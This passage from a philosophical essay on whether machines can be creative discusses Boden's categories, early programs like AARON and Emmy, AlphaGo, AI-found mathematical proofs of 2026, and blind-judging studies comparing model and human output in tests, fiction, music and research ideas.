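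They also keep a weaker form of the praise argument. In their view, calling an ability "creative" expresses approval of it because it tends to give us things we value. When we apply the word to people, this approval usually becomes praise, but we can approve of a machine's ability without thinking the machine deserves anything, which fits the comparison with intelligence.

Defenders of the ability account give up responsibility as a condition of creativity. Stokes and Paul can reply that we approve of a good racehorse's ability too, and that we mean more than this when we call Picasso creative. That seems true of Picasso, but the two sides still disagree about whether the additional praise is part of the meaning of "creative" or reflects something else we believe about him. The ability account also doesn't specify how stable an ability must be or how much novelty it must produce, so people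 who accept it can disagree about a particular machine.

On this account, a machine's material matters only as evidence of its ability. If every silicon device you had met wrote terrible verse, you would have reason to start with lower odds for a new box made of silicon. Enough good new poems should then change your mind, provided you had looked inside and found no drawers. But you would have no reason to lower the odds just because the box was a physical object, since poets are physical too.

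## What machines have produced

On the ability account, the best evidence that something is creative is what it has produced, and machines have been producing work for more than fifty years. Much of the credit for the early work belongs to the people who built the machines.

### AARON and Emmy

Harold Cohen was an established British painter when he began to write AARON, a drawing program, in the early 1970s. He wrote its rules by hand, and the first ones covered matters such as how to close a shape and avoid drawing over it. By the late 1980s he had added rules about which parts a human body has, how they join and how far they bend. AARON combined these rules with random choices to draw acrobats and people among plants. Cohen couldn't foresee the drawings. Museums including the Tate exhibited AARON's work. Later versions also chose colours, and Cohen thought AARON was a better colourist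 than he was.

AARON is a fair example of Boden's exploratory creativity, because it kept producing new pictures within one style but couldn't go beyond it. Boden pointed out that AARON could hide an acrobat's arm behind something but could never draw a one-armed acrobat, because its rules gave every person two arms. Cohen changed the style when it needed changing. He came to see the creativity as lying in his long exchange with the program, not in the program alone, which seems about right.

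The American composer David Cope began a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or Emmy, in 1981, when he was struggling to write an opera. Emmy cut a composer's scores into short fragments and looked for patterns that recurred across several works, which Cope called signatures. It then reassembled the fragments so that each led to the next in a way that suited the composer's style. It produced thousands of chorales in the style of Bach.

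Cope's program Emmy literally recombined human work. This was more like a modest kind of exploration, because it filled in more of a style that Bach had already created. It wasn't combinational creativity in Boden's sense, because the results were meant to sound familiar. Cope also chose whose music to use and which results to release.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. DeepMind had trained one neural network to predict the moves in human games and then improved it by having it play against itself. Another network estimated who was winning, and a search procedure tried possible continuations.

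AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked to some commentators like a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about 1 time in 10,000, so a program that only imitated its training games would almost never have played it. AlphaGo chose the move because its search rated the resulting positions highly, and it won the game. The move broke with conventions that strong players had learned to trust, but it was exploratory because it followed the rules of Go.

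The philosopher Marta Halina, in *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), assessed AlphaGo by the standards that comparative psychologists apply to animals, without regard to what it was made of. These psychologists look for animals that solve new problems by running through scenarios in their minds, and not just by trial and error. Halina argued that AlphaGo's search was a form of scenario building, but that AlphaGo lacked another part of creative problem solving, the ability to work across domains. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas a crow can use what it has learned in one setting to get food in another.

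### A puzzle about switches

Go has a clear standard of value, since a good move is one that helps to win. Mathematics also has one, at least for whether a proof is correct. In 2026 AI systems proved many famous conjectures and disproved others, often in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Passing this check doesn't show that a theorem matters, since a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 would pass too. But mathematicians had picked out these problems as important years or decades earlier, before anyone knew that a machine would solve them, so their choice can't have been biased for or against machines.

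One of these problems, called 3-SAT, is to determine whether n switches can be set so that they satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 4 up, switch 9 down, switch 17 up", and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in the position named. Computer scientists can translate many practical problems in scheduling and chip design into 3-SAT.

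Trying every setting of n switches takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. For 10 switches that is about a thousand, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People had found faster methods, but the best still took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, so each extra switch added about 31 per cent to the work. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth was unavoidable. Their exponential time hypothesis was that, for some fixed number c greater than 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

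In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written refutation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, roughly 10 million words, in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

In outline, the algorithm divides the problem among many groups. When two groups depend on the same switches, each has its own copy, and the computer tests whether the copies agree. The test gives 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The computer multiplies these values by each group's own results and adds everything up to count the settings that satisfy every rule. This takes a lot of computation because the tests link every group to every other, so the computer has to keep track of a huge number of combinations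 at once.

The new algorithm replaces batches of tests with sums of other terms, some positive and some negative, that give exactly the same total. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, analyses one step that uses an old identity about sums of eight squares. The version with two squares shows why minus signs help:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

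Multiplying out the left side gives four products, but the right side has only two squares. If you expand those squares, −2abcd and +2abcd cancel. With eight squares in each bracket, 64 products become 8 squares. In the algorithm, each of the new terms lets the computer combine the groups in an order that takes less computation, and this saves more computation than the extra terms add.

The algorithm then merges groups and repeats the trick. Each round squares the number of groups, from 4 to 16 to 256, which doubles the logarithm of that number. It also multiplies the exponent of the cost, measured per shared bit, by about 1/√2. Two rounds therefore make the logarithm four times as large and halve the exponent, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(logarithm). For n switches, this leads to a total of about

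2^(constant × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

steps. Here the number multiplying n keeps shrinking as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c you choose. That is exactly what the hypothesis had ruled out.

It shrinks extremely slowly. Even after improving the algorithm, Majdoddin estimated that it would overtake the best older methods for general 3-SAT only at about 2^8,600,000,000 switches. Nobody will ever run it on a problem where it helps. Its only value is in helping us understand computation, which is a reminder that "effective" in the standard definition of creativity can't just mean "useful".

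The paper cites 92 earlier works, some on satisfiability and others on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system closely connected with the eight-square identity. Bringing the two subjects together is combinational creativity of a high order. It is less clear whether it was also transformational. Like Kekulé, the model found something that a widely shared assumption had ruled out. But *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that depended on the hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form if researchers instead assume an older one from 1990. Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the OpenAI algorithm gives nothing new for other famous hard problems such as the travelling salesman.

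After a machine found the first proof, people soon found simpler versions. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas of the constructions were their own but that ChatGPT had been "invaluable" in exploring approaches. Credit for the simplest proofs therefore belongs to both people and machines.

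### Codes, permanents and primes

OpenAI had released hundreds of results earlier in October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximate one is very hard. Proofs in this area often encode a possible solution as a much longer string, so that a few random checks will expose mistakes. Researchers had relied on a small number of these codes.

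The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband Aaronson (2026) published the text messages she sent on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code", which she called "some alien craziness", different from the long code and the short code that specialists knew. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, and she still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

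These are Moshkovitz's first impressions, but she was well placed to recognise a familiar idea and had little reason to overstate the machine's originality. If she is right about the code, it is the best candidate here for transformational creativity, because it added a kind of object that specialists hadn't been considering. The paper also proved the conjecture's main applications without relying on the conjecture.

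In November the two companies proved another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate it in a few thousand steps. The conjecture, which Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

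Aaronson (2026) compares the two proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that, up to constants, a formula-like circuit for the permanent of a table with n rows needs at least n^((log n)^(1/3)) operations. Because the exponent grows with n, no fixed power of n is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. OpenAI released its proof a few hours after Anthropic did, but the proof was just as P-creative if OpenAI's system worked independently.

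The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If every whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, a difference of 129, which is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. In essence, the hypothesis is that however far you count, the difference never gets much bigger than the square root of the number you have reached.

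On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean confirmed the proof the next day, and that other mathematicians checked it with several different programs. Yates thinks it may be mathematics' version of AlphaGo's move 37.

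The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less clear evidence of machine creativity than the 3-SAT algorithm, because Alpöge did more of the work. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler setting and steered the work towards one that might let him combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. That sounds like combinational creativity by a partnership. It is hard to be more exact, because the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas.

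### Do the machines only recombine what people have done?

The models behind these results learned from a vast amount of human mathematics. A sceptic can say they rearranged it, much as Emmy rearranged Bach's music.

If this means that the models copied the proofs, it is false. Nobody had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for them to copy. That makes open problems better evidence than poems, since a machine that produces good poems might be reproducing someone else's, and a reader can never be sure that a good line is new.

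The sceptic may mean instead that the models combined existing ideas. This is partly true, and one of the best examples is OpenAI's result of May 2026 on the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that this number could grow only very slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which it grows substantially faster than he conjectured, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the model as bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People improved the result within weeks. But combining existing ideas is combinational creativity. Boden found that the programs of 2009 lacked the knowledge to make apt combinations, and a system has to make apt combinations to solve an open problem by combining remote ideas.

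The objection could also be that a machine can only produce combinations of old ideas. Moshkovitz's description of the new code is evidence against this. A sceptic can answer that the code must have been built from simpler mathematical notions. It surely was, but so was Newton's calculus, which people still consider original.

In 2017 DeepMind tested what a Go program could do without human examples. It gave AlphaGo Zero, a new version of AlphaGo, only the rules and let it learn by playing against itself. The new version won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It also rediscovered many standard human openings and later abandoned some of them. No one has trained a system this way to do mathematics at the level of the 2026 results, so the systems behind those results do owe a great deal to human mathematicians. That is a good reason to share the credit, as we do when a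 mathematician builds on the work of others.

### Is it just search with a checker?

A different complaint is that the machines try things until a checker accepts one. Gaut made a similar criticism of Deep Blue, and some of what we know about the mathematics seems to fit it. Anthropic reports that, in work that led to an earlier partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis, Claude first tried 650 ideas and none worked. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, then told it to try again. It coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half before it succeeded.

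OpenAI also solved only a small share of the problems it attempted. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) counts 372 solved problems but notes that the AI solved under 10 per cent of those it received, which means it received more than 3,700. However, experts had failed to solve these problems, and a mathematician who solved even one in twenty famous problems would be among the greatest in history.

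Blind guessing could have contributed little to the 3-SAT algorithm. The model wrote 14 million tokens, enough for 14,000 attempts if each took only 1,000 tokens. In that many attempts, a blind guesser could expect to get about 14 yes-or-no choices right, since 14 such choices have 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations. An argument that draws on octonions, tensor networks and satisfiability involves far more than 14 choices, most of which have many more than two options. So the model must have ruled out nearly all the bad options before writing them down. A checker can't do this, because it can only assess an argument that already exists.

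This separates the 2026 systems from Ventura's RASTER and Gelernter's geometry program, both of which searched blindly. The remaining difference between machines and people is one of quantity. A machine can fail 650 times in a session, whereas a person might take years to fail as often. But we don't usually think less of people for discarding many bad ideas, provided they recognise the good one.

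The objection is right that the machines haven't had to choose the problem or decide what would count as a solution, because someone else had already done both. Inventing a fruitful question, or a definition that reorganises a subject, requires judging what is worth pursuing with nothing to check the answer against.

### Stories, pictures and unreadable proofs

No program can verify that a short story is good the way Lean can verify that a proof is correct. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a metafictional story about AI and grief that he had asked an unreleased model to write. The novelist Jeanette Winterson, writing in the *Guardian*, called it beautiful and moving, and welcomed the chance to read something by a different kind of intelligence. Another novelist, Nick Harkaway, found it elegant but empty, and neither of them made a mistake that the other could point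 to.

The story's narrator, an AI, calls itself "a democracy of ghosts", a striking phrase for a machine that learned from the writing of so many people, some of them dead. The phrase also appears in Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin* (1957), whose hero dimly believes in such a democracy. A defender of machine creativity can say that moving the phrase from the afterlife to a language model is a clever combination. But a reader who didn't know *Pnin* would credit the model with a phrase it hadn't invented, so the recombination objection is much stronger here than in mathematics.

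In visual art it is often hard to tell how much the machine contributed, because artists such as Refik Anadol choose the data, adjust the system and decide how to display the results. Anadol and Cohen both had work in Christie's early 2025 auction of art made with AI, which raised more than $700,000. Thousands of artists signed a letter asking Christie's to cancel the sale, because many of the works used models that companies had trained on other people's art without permission. They objected mainly to exploitation, and that objection doesn't depend on whether machines can be creative.

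Mathematicians have also criticized how these systems write. Moshkovitz compared the Unique Games paper to the writing of a person on psychedelics, with "lots of name dropping" and irrelevant citations. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". The systems did brilliant work when a computer could check it but were bad at holding a reader's attention.

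This probably has something to do with training. Engineers can reward a model automatically for every correct proof, but for a story they have to rely on people's preferences or another model's imitation of them. A story that most people mildly like may score better than one that a few people will love. That is a reason to expect progress in literature to be slower and harder to measure. It doesn't show that progress must stop, and Winterson would say some has already happened.

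The sceptic is therefore right that success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to art. But the argument from physical nature is supposed to show that no machine can be creative at anything, so one creative machine in any field would refute it. Someone who says that machines can be creative in mathematics but never in art is making a new claim, which needs a reason that applies only to art. That reason can't be that machines are physical, because the machine that proves theorems is physical too.

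### Which claims these results refute

The 2026 results refute the prediction that no computer could produce work that even seemed creative, though earlier work may already have done so. Specialists judged the results new, many were surprising, and their value didn't depend on anyone's taste. Most experts had believed the exponential time hypothesis and Erdős's conjecture, but both turned out to be false, which is hard to explain if machines can only repeat what experts think.

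The proofs also refute the claim that a machine can discover only what its makers already know how to find. No one at Anthropic knew how to solve 3-SAT in fewer than exponentially many steps. Roli and colleagues' claim that mathematical insight "is not algorithmic" is more ambiguous. It is false if insight means whatever it takes to get from an open problem to a proof, since algorithms have now done that. But insight could also mean the experience Wiles compared to finding a light switch, and the proofs don't show whether a machine can have it. They don't affect Lucas and Penrose's argument, which was never about ordinary theorems like these.

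Kelly allowed in 2019 that a machine that produced a clever proof of a hard open problem might count as a creative mathematician, and there is now a candidate by that standard. Other sceptics offered no such standard, and someone who believes that creativity requires consciousness, responsibility or a non-physical mind can accept every proof and still deny that the machine was creative. The proofs don't refute premise 2 of the argument from physical nature either, because that premise never depended on what machines could produce. But its defenders can no longer support it by claiming that machines can't do mathematics and asking what else could explain the failure.

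In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about a "neverending shell game", in which critics dismiss each new achievement and promise to reconsider after the next one. The complaint is fair against people who make predictions and then forget them, but less fair against Häggström's colleague, who said that no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Posing a question is different from answering one. But the colleague's claim is about what machines have done so far. If a machine poses such a question and the colleague still says that it isn't creative, then the lack of such a question was not the real objection.

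## Experiments that compare machine and human work with the maker hidden

Winterson and Harkaway disagreed about the AI's story, but both knew that an AI had written it, and their views of machines may have influenced their judgments. Researchers can remove this influence by mixing machine and human work and having judges assess it without knowing who made what, or by scoring all of it with a fixed rule. This puts into practice Amabile's view that judges shouldn't need to know where a product came from. Other experiments reveal the maker, or lie about it, to measure the influence itself.

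These experiments can help answer Boden's second question, whether a computer could appear to be creative, but not her fourth, whether one really could be. A judge who rates a poem highly still doesn't know whether the machine composed it or copied it from an existing source.

### Scoring a creativity test

Many of these experiments use tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with varied ideas when a question has no single right answer. In the Alternative Uses Task, people suggest unusual uses for an everyday object. Sometimes raters judge how original each use is, and sometimes researchers count how many other participants thought of it. *Placebo can enhance creativity* gives 0 points for a use that at least 5 per cent of participants mention, 1 point for one that 2 to 5 per cent mention, and 2 points for anything rarer.

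Suppose that 200 people list uses for a brick. A doorstop, which 60 of them suggest, scores 0 points. Grinding the brick into red pigment, which 8 suggest, scores 1, and printing rectangles with it, which 2 suggest, scores 2. Now suppose that Ann lists two uses that score 2 points each, while Ben lists ten, five scoring 1 point and five scoring 0. If we average the points, as the placebo researchers did, Ann wins by 2 to 0.5. *The rhythmic mind*, which also used a brick, added the points up instead, and by that rule Ben wins by 5 to 4. The choice of rule matters when one of the contestants is a chatbot, because it will keep listing uses for as long as it is asked to.

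Rarity also changes over time. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) notes that using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone was once a rare answer and is now one of the most common. Olson and colleagues devised the Divergent Association Task partly to avoid this problem. The test-taker lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a computer scores the first seven valid ones.

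The computer uses a model called GloVe, which represents each word as a direction in a space with many dimensions. GloVe learned these directions from billions of web pages, and words that occur in similar contexts point in similar directions. The distance between two words is

100 × (1 − cosine of the angle between them)

which is 0 if they point the same way and 100 if they are at right angles. One participant wrote "bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree", which gives 21 pairs:

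| | bag | bee | burger | feast | office | shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **bee** | 77 | | | | | |
| **burger** | 74 | 76 | | | | |
| **feast** | 85 | 77 | 61 | | | |
| **office** | 81 | 90 | 86 | 92 | | |
| **shoes** | 50 | 86 | 86 | 89 | 79 | |
| **tree** | 73 | 59 | 86 | 73 | 78 | 80 |

The distances add up to 1,638, and dividing by 21 gives a score of 78, about average. The closest pair is bag and shoes, presumably because the two are often sold on the same web pages. Someone who listed seven parts of the body scored 50, and someone who wrote "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scored 95.

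It isn't obvious that this has much to do with creativity. Olson and colleagues' evidence is that people who score well on it also tend to do well on other creativity tests. In their first study, its correlation with originality on the Alternative Uses Task was 0.32 for all participants and 0.50 for those who had followed the instructions most closely. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be none.)

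### From the first chatbots to 100,000 people

In 2023 several teams gave these tests to chatbots. Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023), in *The originality of machines*, used the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which include tasks such as improving a toy or imagining what would follow from an improbable event. They collected eight sets of answers from GPT-4 and 24 from students. Assistants copied GPT-4's answers by hand so that the testing company's scorers couldn't tell them from the students'. All eight GPT-4 sets scored in the top 1 per cent for originality compared with a national sample of 2,718 students, while the 24 students averaged around the 59th percentile.

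The test is commercially protected, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen the questions before. But the students had a time limit, while GPT-4 had only a limit on the number of answers, so its equally high score for producing many ideas means little. The eight sets also came from one model, so they are weaker evidence than sets from eight different people would have been.

In *Artificial muses*, Haase and Hanel (2023) asked 100 people and five chatbots for uses of trousers, a ball, a tyre, a fork and a toothbrush. Six raters who didn't know where the answers came from found no difference in originality, on average, between the people and the chatbots. GPT-4 came out too late for the main analysis, and only a scoring program rated its answers, because human raters would probably have guessed that a machine wrote them. The program rated about 9 of the 100 people as more original than GPT-4. In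 *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people on three tests and found it more original on all of them, even after allowing for the number of answers.

The largest comparison so far is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026). It compared answers to the Divergent Association Task from 100,000 people with 500 answers from each of several models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models scored above the human average, but none beat the average of the more creative half, and the gap was wider for the top tenth. With its temperature turned up, GPT-4 scored 85.6 on average, higher than 72 per cent of people. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023), GPT-4 scored higher than 96 per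 cent of people on the same test, so a model's percentile probably depends a lot on its settings and on which people it is compared with.

Other studies found that models do well on average but rarely excel. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models in early 2025. On the Alternative Uses Task, every model did better than the average person, but only 0.28 per cent of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10 per cent of human ones. If the models' answers had varied in quality as people's do, roughly 36 times as many would have reached it. They also found that the same model could give both poor and original answers to the same question, so results based on a single answer may mostly reflect luck. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* reports that models were no more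 creative than people on average, and that people did better at the top end.

In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models, the largest of which had more than 100,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The same happened when the models wrote film synopses.

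Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* and concluded that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.5 puts the average model answer above 69 per cent of people, and a lead of 2.6 puts it above more than 99 per cent. The range is very wide partly because researchers used different tests and scored them differently.

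### Random words beat the models

A program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary scores higher on the Divergent Association Task than a language model. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) tested this in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* with a large database of English words and a newer way of measuring the distance between words, and no family of models beat the random words at any temperature. The task rewards novelty without checking whether the words are appropriate to anything, so it can't separate creativity from what Kant called original nonsense.

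The test can still work for people, because they find it hard to choose words at random. Someone who has just written "cat" has to resist writing "dog", and Olson and colleagues suggest that the test may measure the ability to resist such associations or to reach more remote ones. A program that picks words at random has no associations to resist, but language models do. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that models scored higher when asked for very different words than when asked for any ten words. So the models were following the test's instructions, but that doesn't show that they were using the ability the test measures in people.

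Among people, skill at naming unrelated words correlates with other creative abilities, but that correlation doesn't establish what a machine's score means. Similarly, the time someone takes to climb ten flights of stairs is a fair guide to their fitness, because people who do well on it also do well at running and swimming. That evidence comes only from people, so it doesn't apply to a lift, which gets to the top faster than anyone without being fit.

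Training makes the scores even harder to interpret. Haase and Hanel pointed out that the chatbots may have learned from web pages that contain people's answers to the Alternative Uses Task. A person who had read thousands of good uses for a fork would also score well, but we would attribute the score to preparation. A protected test, such as the one Guzik and colleagues used, keeps the exact questions out of a model's training data, but that data may still include text about hundreds of similar questions.

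Nakajima and colleagues wanted to reward appropriateness as well as novelty, so they gave the models a cue word and asked for ten words that were all related to it but very different from each other. For "unity", one model's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller models often did best on this test, while more advanced ones chose more fitting but less novel words. Zhuo and colleagues had found that larger models did better on the original task, so which model counts as more creative depends on the test.

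The history of the models is another reason not to rely on these tests. GPT-4 already scored in the top 1 per cent for originality in 2023, but it was far from able to prove the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026. Even among people, divergent thinking is only weakly related to other measures of creativity. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.27, so divergent thinking accounts for only about 7 per cent (0.27 squared) of the differences between people on those measures.

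### Poems and fiction

Blind tests of whole works avoid some of these problems, because judges can respond to anything in the work. In a test published in 2024, the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-expert readers poems by famous poets and poems ChatGPT had written in the same poets' styles. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which, and on average they rated ChatGPT's poems higher. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* cites similar results for faces, artworks and other texts, and notes that people's guesses can be near chance even when they feel very sure.

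One poem can be better than another even if people can't tell them apart. Most people can't tell a fine violin from a decent one either, so it matters who the judges are.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 readers with the same kind of training as the writers, and 516 other readers with a college education, compared pairs of passages without knowing that one was by a person and the other by an AI. The readers made 10,920 judgements in all.

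The models first worked from instructions and a few examples. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors, which is called fine-tuning. The readers chose the AI's passage in about these percentages of pairs:

| | Better writing | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, trained readers | 27 | 29 |
| Instructions only, general readers | 57 | 51 |
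| Fine-tuned, trained readers | 58 | 74 |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 70 | 80 |

(For the models that had only instructions, the percentages come from converting odds ratios. The trained readers' odds ratio for better writing was 0.13, which may sound as if they chose the AI about one time in nine. But it is the odds of choosing the AI divided by the odds of choosing the person. If readers chose the AI in a share p of the pairs, the ratio is (p ÷ (1 − p))², and setting this equal to 0.13 gives p ≈ 0.27.)

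The trained readers' verdict reversed after fine-tuning, so their first verdict doesn't hold for language models in general. Training on small, carefully chosen collections helped here, as Langland-Hassan had expected. The general readers' preferences are harder to interpret because they hardly agreed about quality. Their agreement on the first set of passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

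The trained readers may also have been able to tell which passages were AI-written. A detection program identified 97 per cent of the passages from the first set as AI-written, and the more confident the program was, the less the readers liked a passage. They may have disliked the clichés themselves, or recognised them as a sign of AI and disliked the passages for that reason. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés, but it also reduced the program's detection rate to 3 per cent, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

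The readers judged which passage was better written and which was the closer imitation, but not which was more original. The fine-tuned model had also been trained on everything the author had published. The result is strong evidence that a machine can write well in an existing style, which Boden would call exploratory creativity, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine could develop a style as distinctive as Han Kang's.

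### Music and research ideas

In an early music test, more than 1,600 people listened to harmonies that Bach and a program called DeepBach had produced for the same melody. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can you tell if this music was composed by artificial intelligence?* (2017), more than half of them attributed DeepBach's harmonies to Bach, while 75 per cent correctly identified Bach's own. As a group, then, the listeners could still hear a difference.

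More recent systems produce whole songs with vocals. *The authenticity crisis* describes a study in which people listened to pairs of songs without knowing who had made them and chose the one that sounded more realistic. The researchers ranked the results with the Elo system used in chess, and songs from two commercial generators, Producer.ai and Udio, ranked above songs by people. But a thoroughly conventional song can sound realistic, so the ranking doesn't measure creativity.

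*Art-ificial Intelligence?* (Koenfucius, 2026) describes a better design by a music historian, who asked people to listen to 16 one-minute baroque pieces, some by composers and some by recent AI models. The listeners rated each piece, guessed who made it, and said whether they recognised it. The last question matters because anyone who recognises a piece isn't judging it blind.

Research ideas are hard to judge for a different reason, because an idea can seem good in a proposal but fail when someone tries it. In 2024 the computer scientists Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language technology researchers. Some wrote proposals for new projects, and others reviewed these alongside proposals from a language model without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the machine's ideas more novel.

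In 2025 the same team randomly assigned proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying them out. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing whose ideas they were. Scores fell more for the machine's ideas than for the human ones, and the machine's lead disappeared. The first reviewers had apparently been better at recognising an unusual idea than at predicting whether it would work. This weakens judgments of machine creativity based on untested ideas, though the same problem applies to human ideas. The model that generated the ideas was much weaker than the systems that produced the proofs of 2026.

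### Good answers that resemble each other

A program that answered the Divergent Association Task with the same list every time, "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin", would score 95 on each attempt and beat nearly everyone. Real models vary their answers more, but Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that 70 per cent of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope" and 60 per cent contained "elephant". More than 90 per cent of the lists from a later version, GPT-4-turbo, contained "ocean". People's most common word was "car", which appeared in 1.4 per cent of their lists.

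The best recent evidence on variety comes from Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked native and non-native speakers of English to write creative metaphors. Some had no help, some received metaphors and explanations suggested by an AI, and some wrote their own metaphor and then had an AI help to explain it. Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so a lower number means more variety:

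| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas, but their similarity hardly changed when it helped only with the explanation. The 351 people who rated the metaphors without knowing about the AI gave higher marks on average to writers who had received its ideas. So an individual writer has a reason to accept the AI's ideas, even though the metaphors as a group become less varied.

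Dong and Yakura then replaced the participants with three models, two of them recent (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5). They gave the models descriptions of the real participants, including their age, education and first language, and asked the models to write as those people would. Every set of machine metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the one in which people had used the AI's ideas. The best model reached about 75 per cent of the variety of people working alone. Having the models write in the participants' native languages and then translate increased the variety, but not enough to close the gap.

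Raising the temperature also helped, but for most models the similarity levelled off at around 0.50. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o mini, fell below that, at the highest temperature, where about one word in seven was gibberish. More capable models have come out since, so the gap may still close, but it has persisted from GPT-4 to models of 2026.

It is less clear what this implies about whether a machine is creative. Each time researchers ask a model for a metaphor, it has no memory of its earlier answers. If we asked one poet for a metaphor about the moon 500 times and erased the poet's memory each time, many of the answers would probably compare the moon to a lantern. Comparing 500 answers from one model with answers from 500 people is a good way to find out what we would lose by replacing the people with the model. But a poet or a model that kept repeating the same metaphor might still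 be creative.

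## How people judge when they know the maker is a machine

Blind tests try to keep people's opinions of machines out of their ratings. To measure how much those opinions matter, researchers keep the work the same and change only what they tell people about its maker. If people find a painting more creative when they think a person painted it, the painting itself can't explain the difference.

### The same painting with two labels

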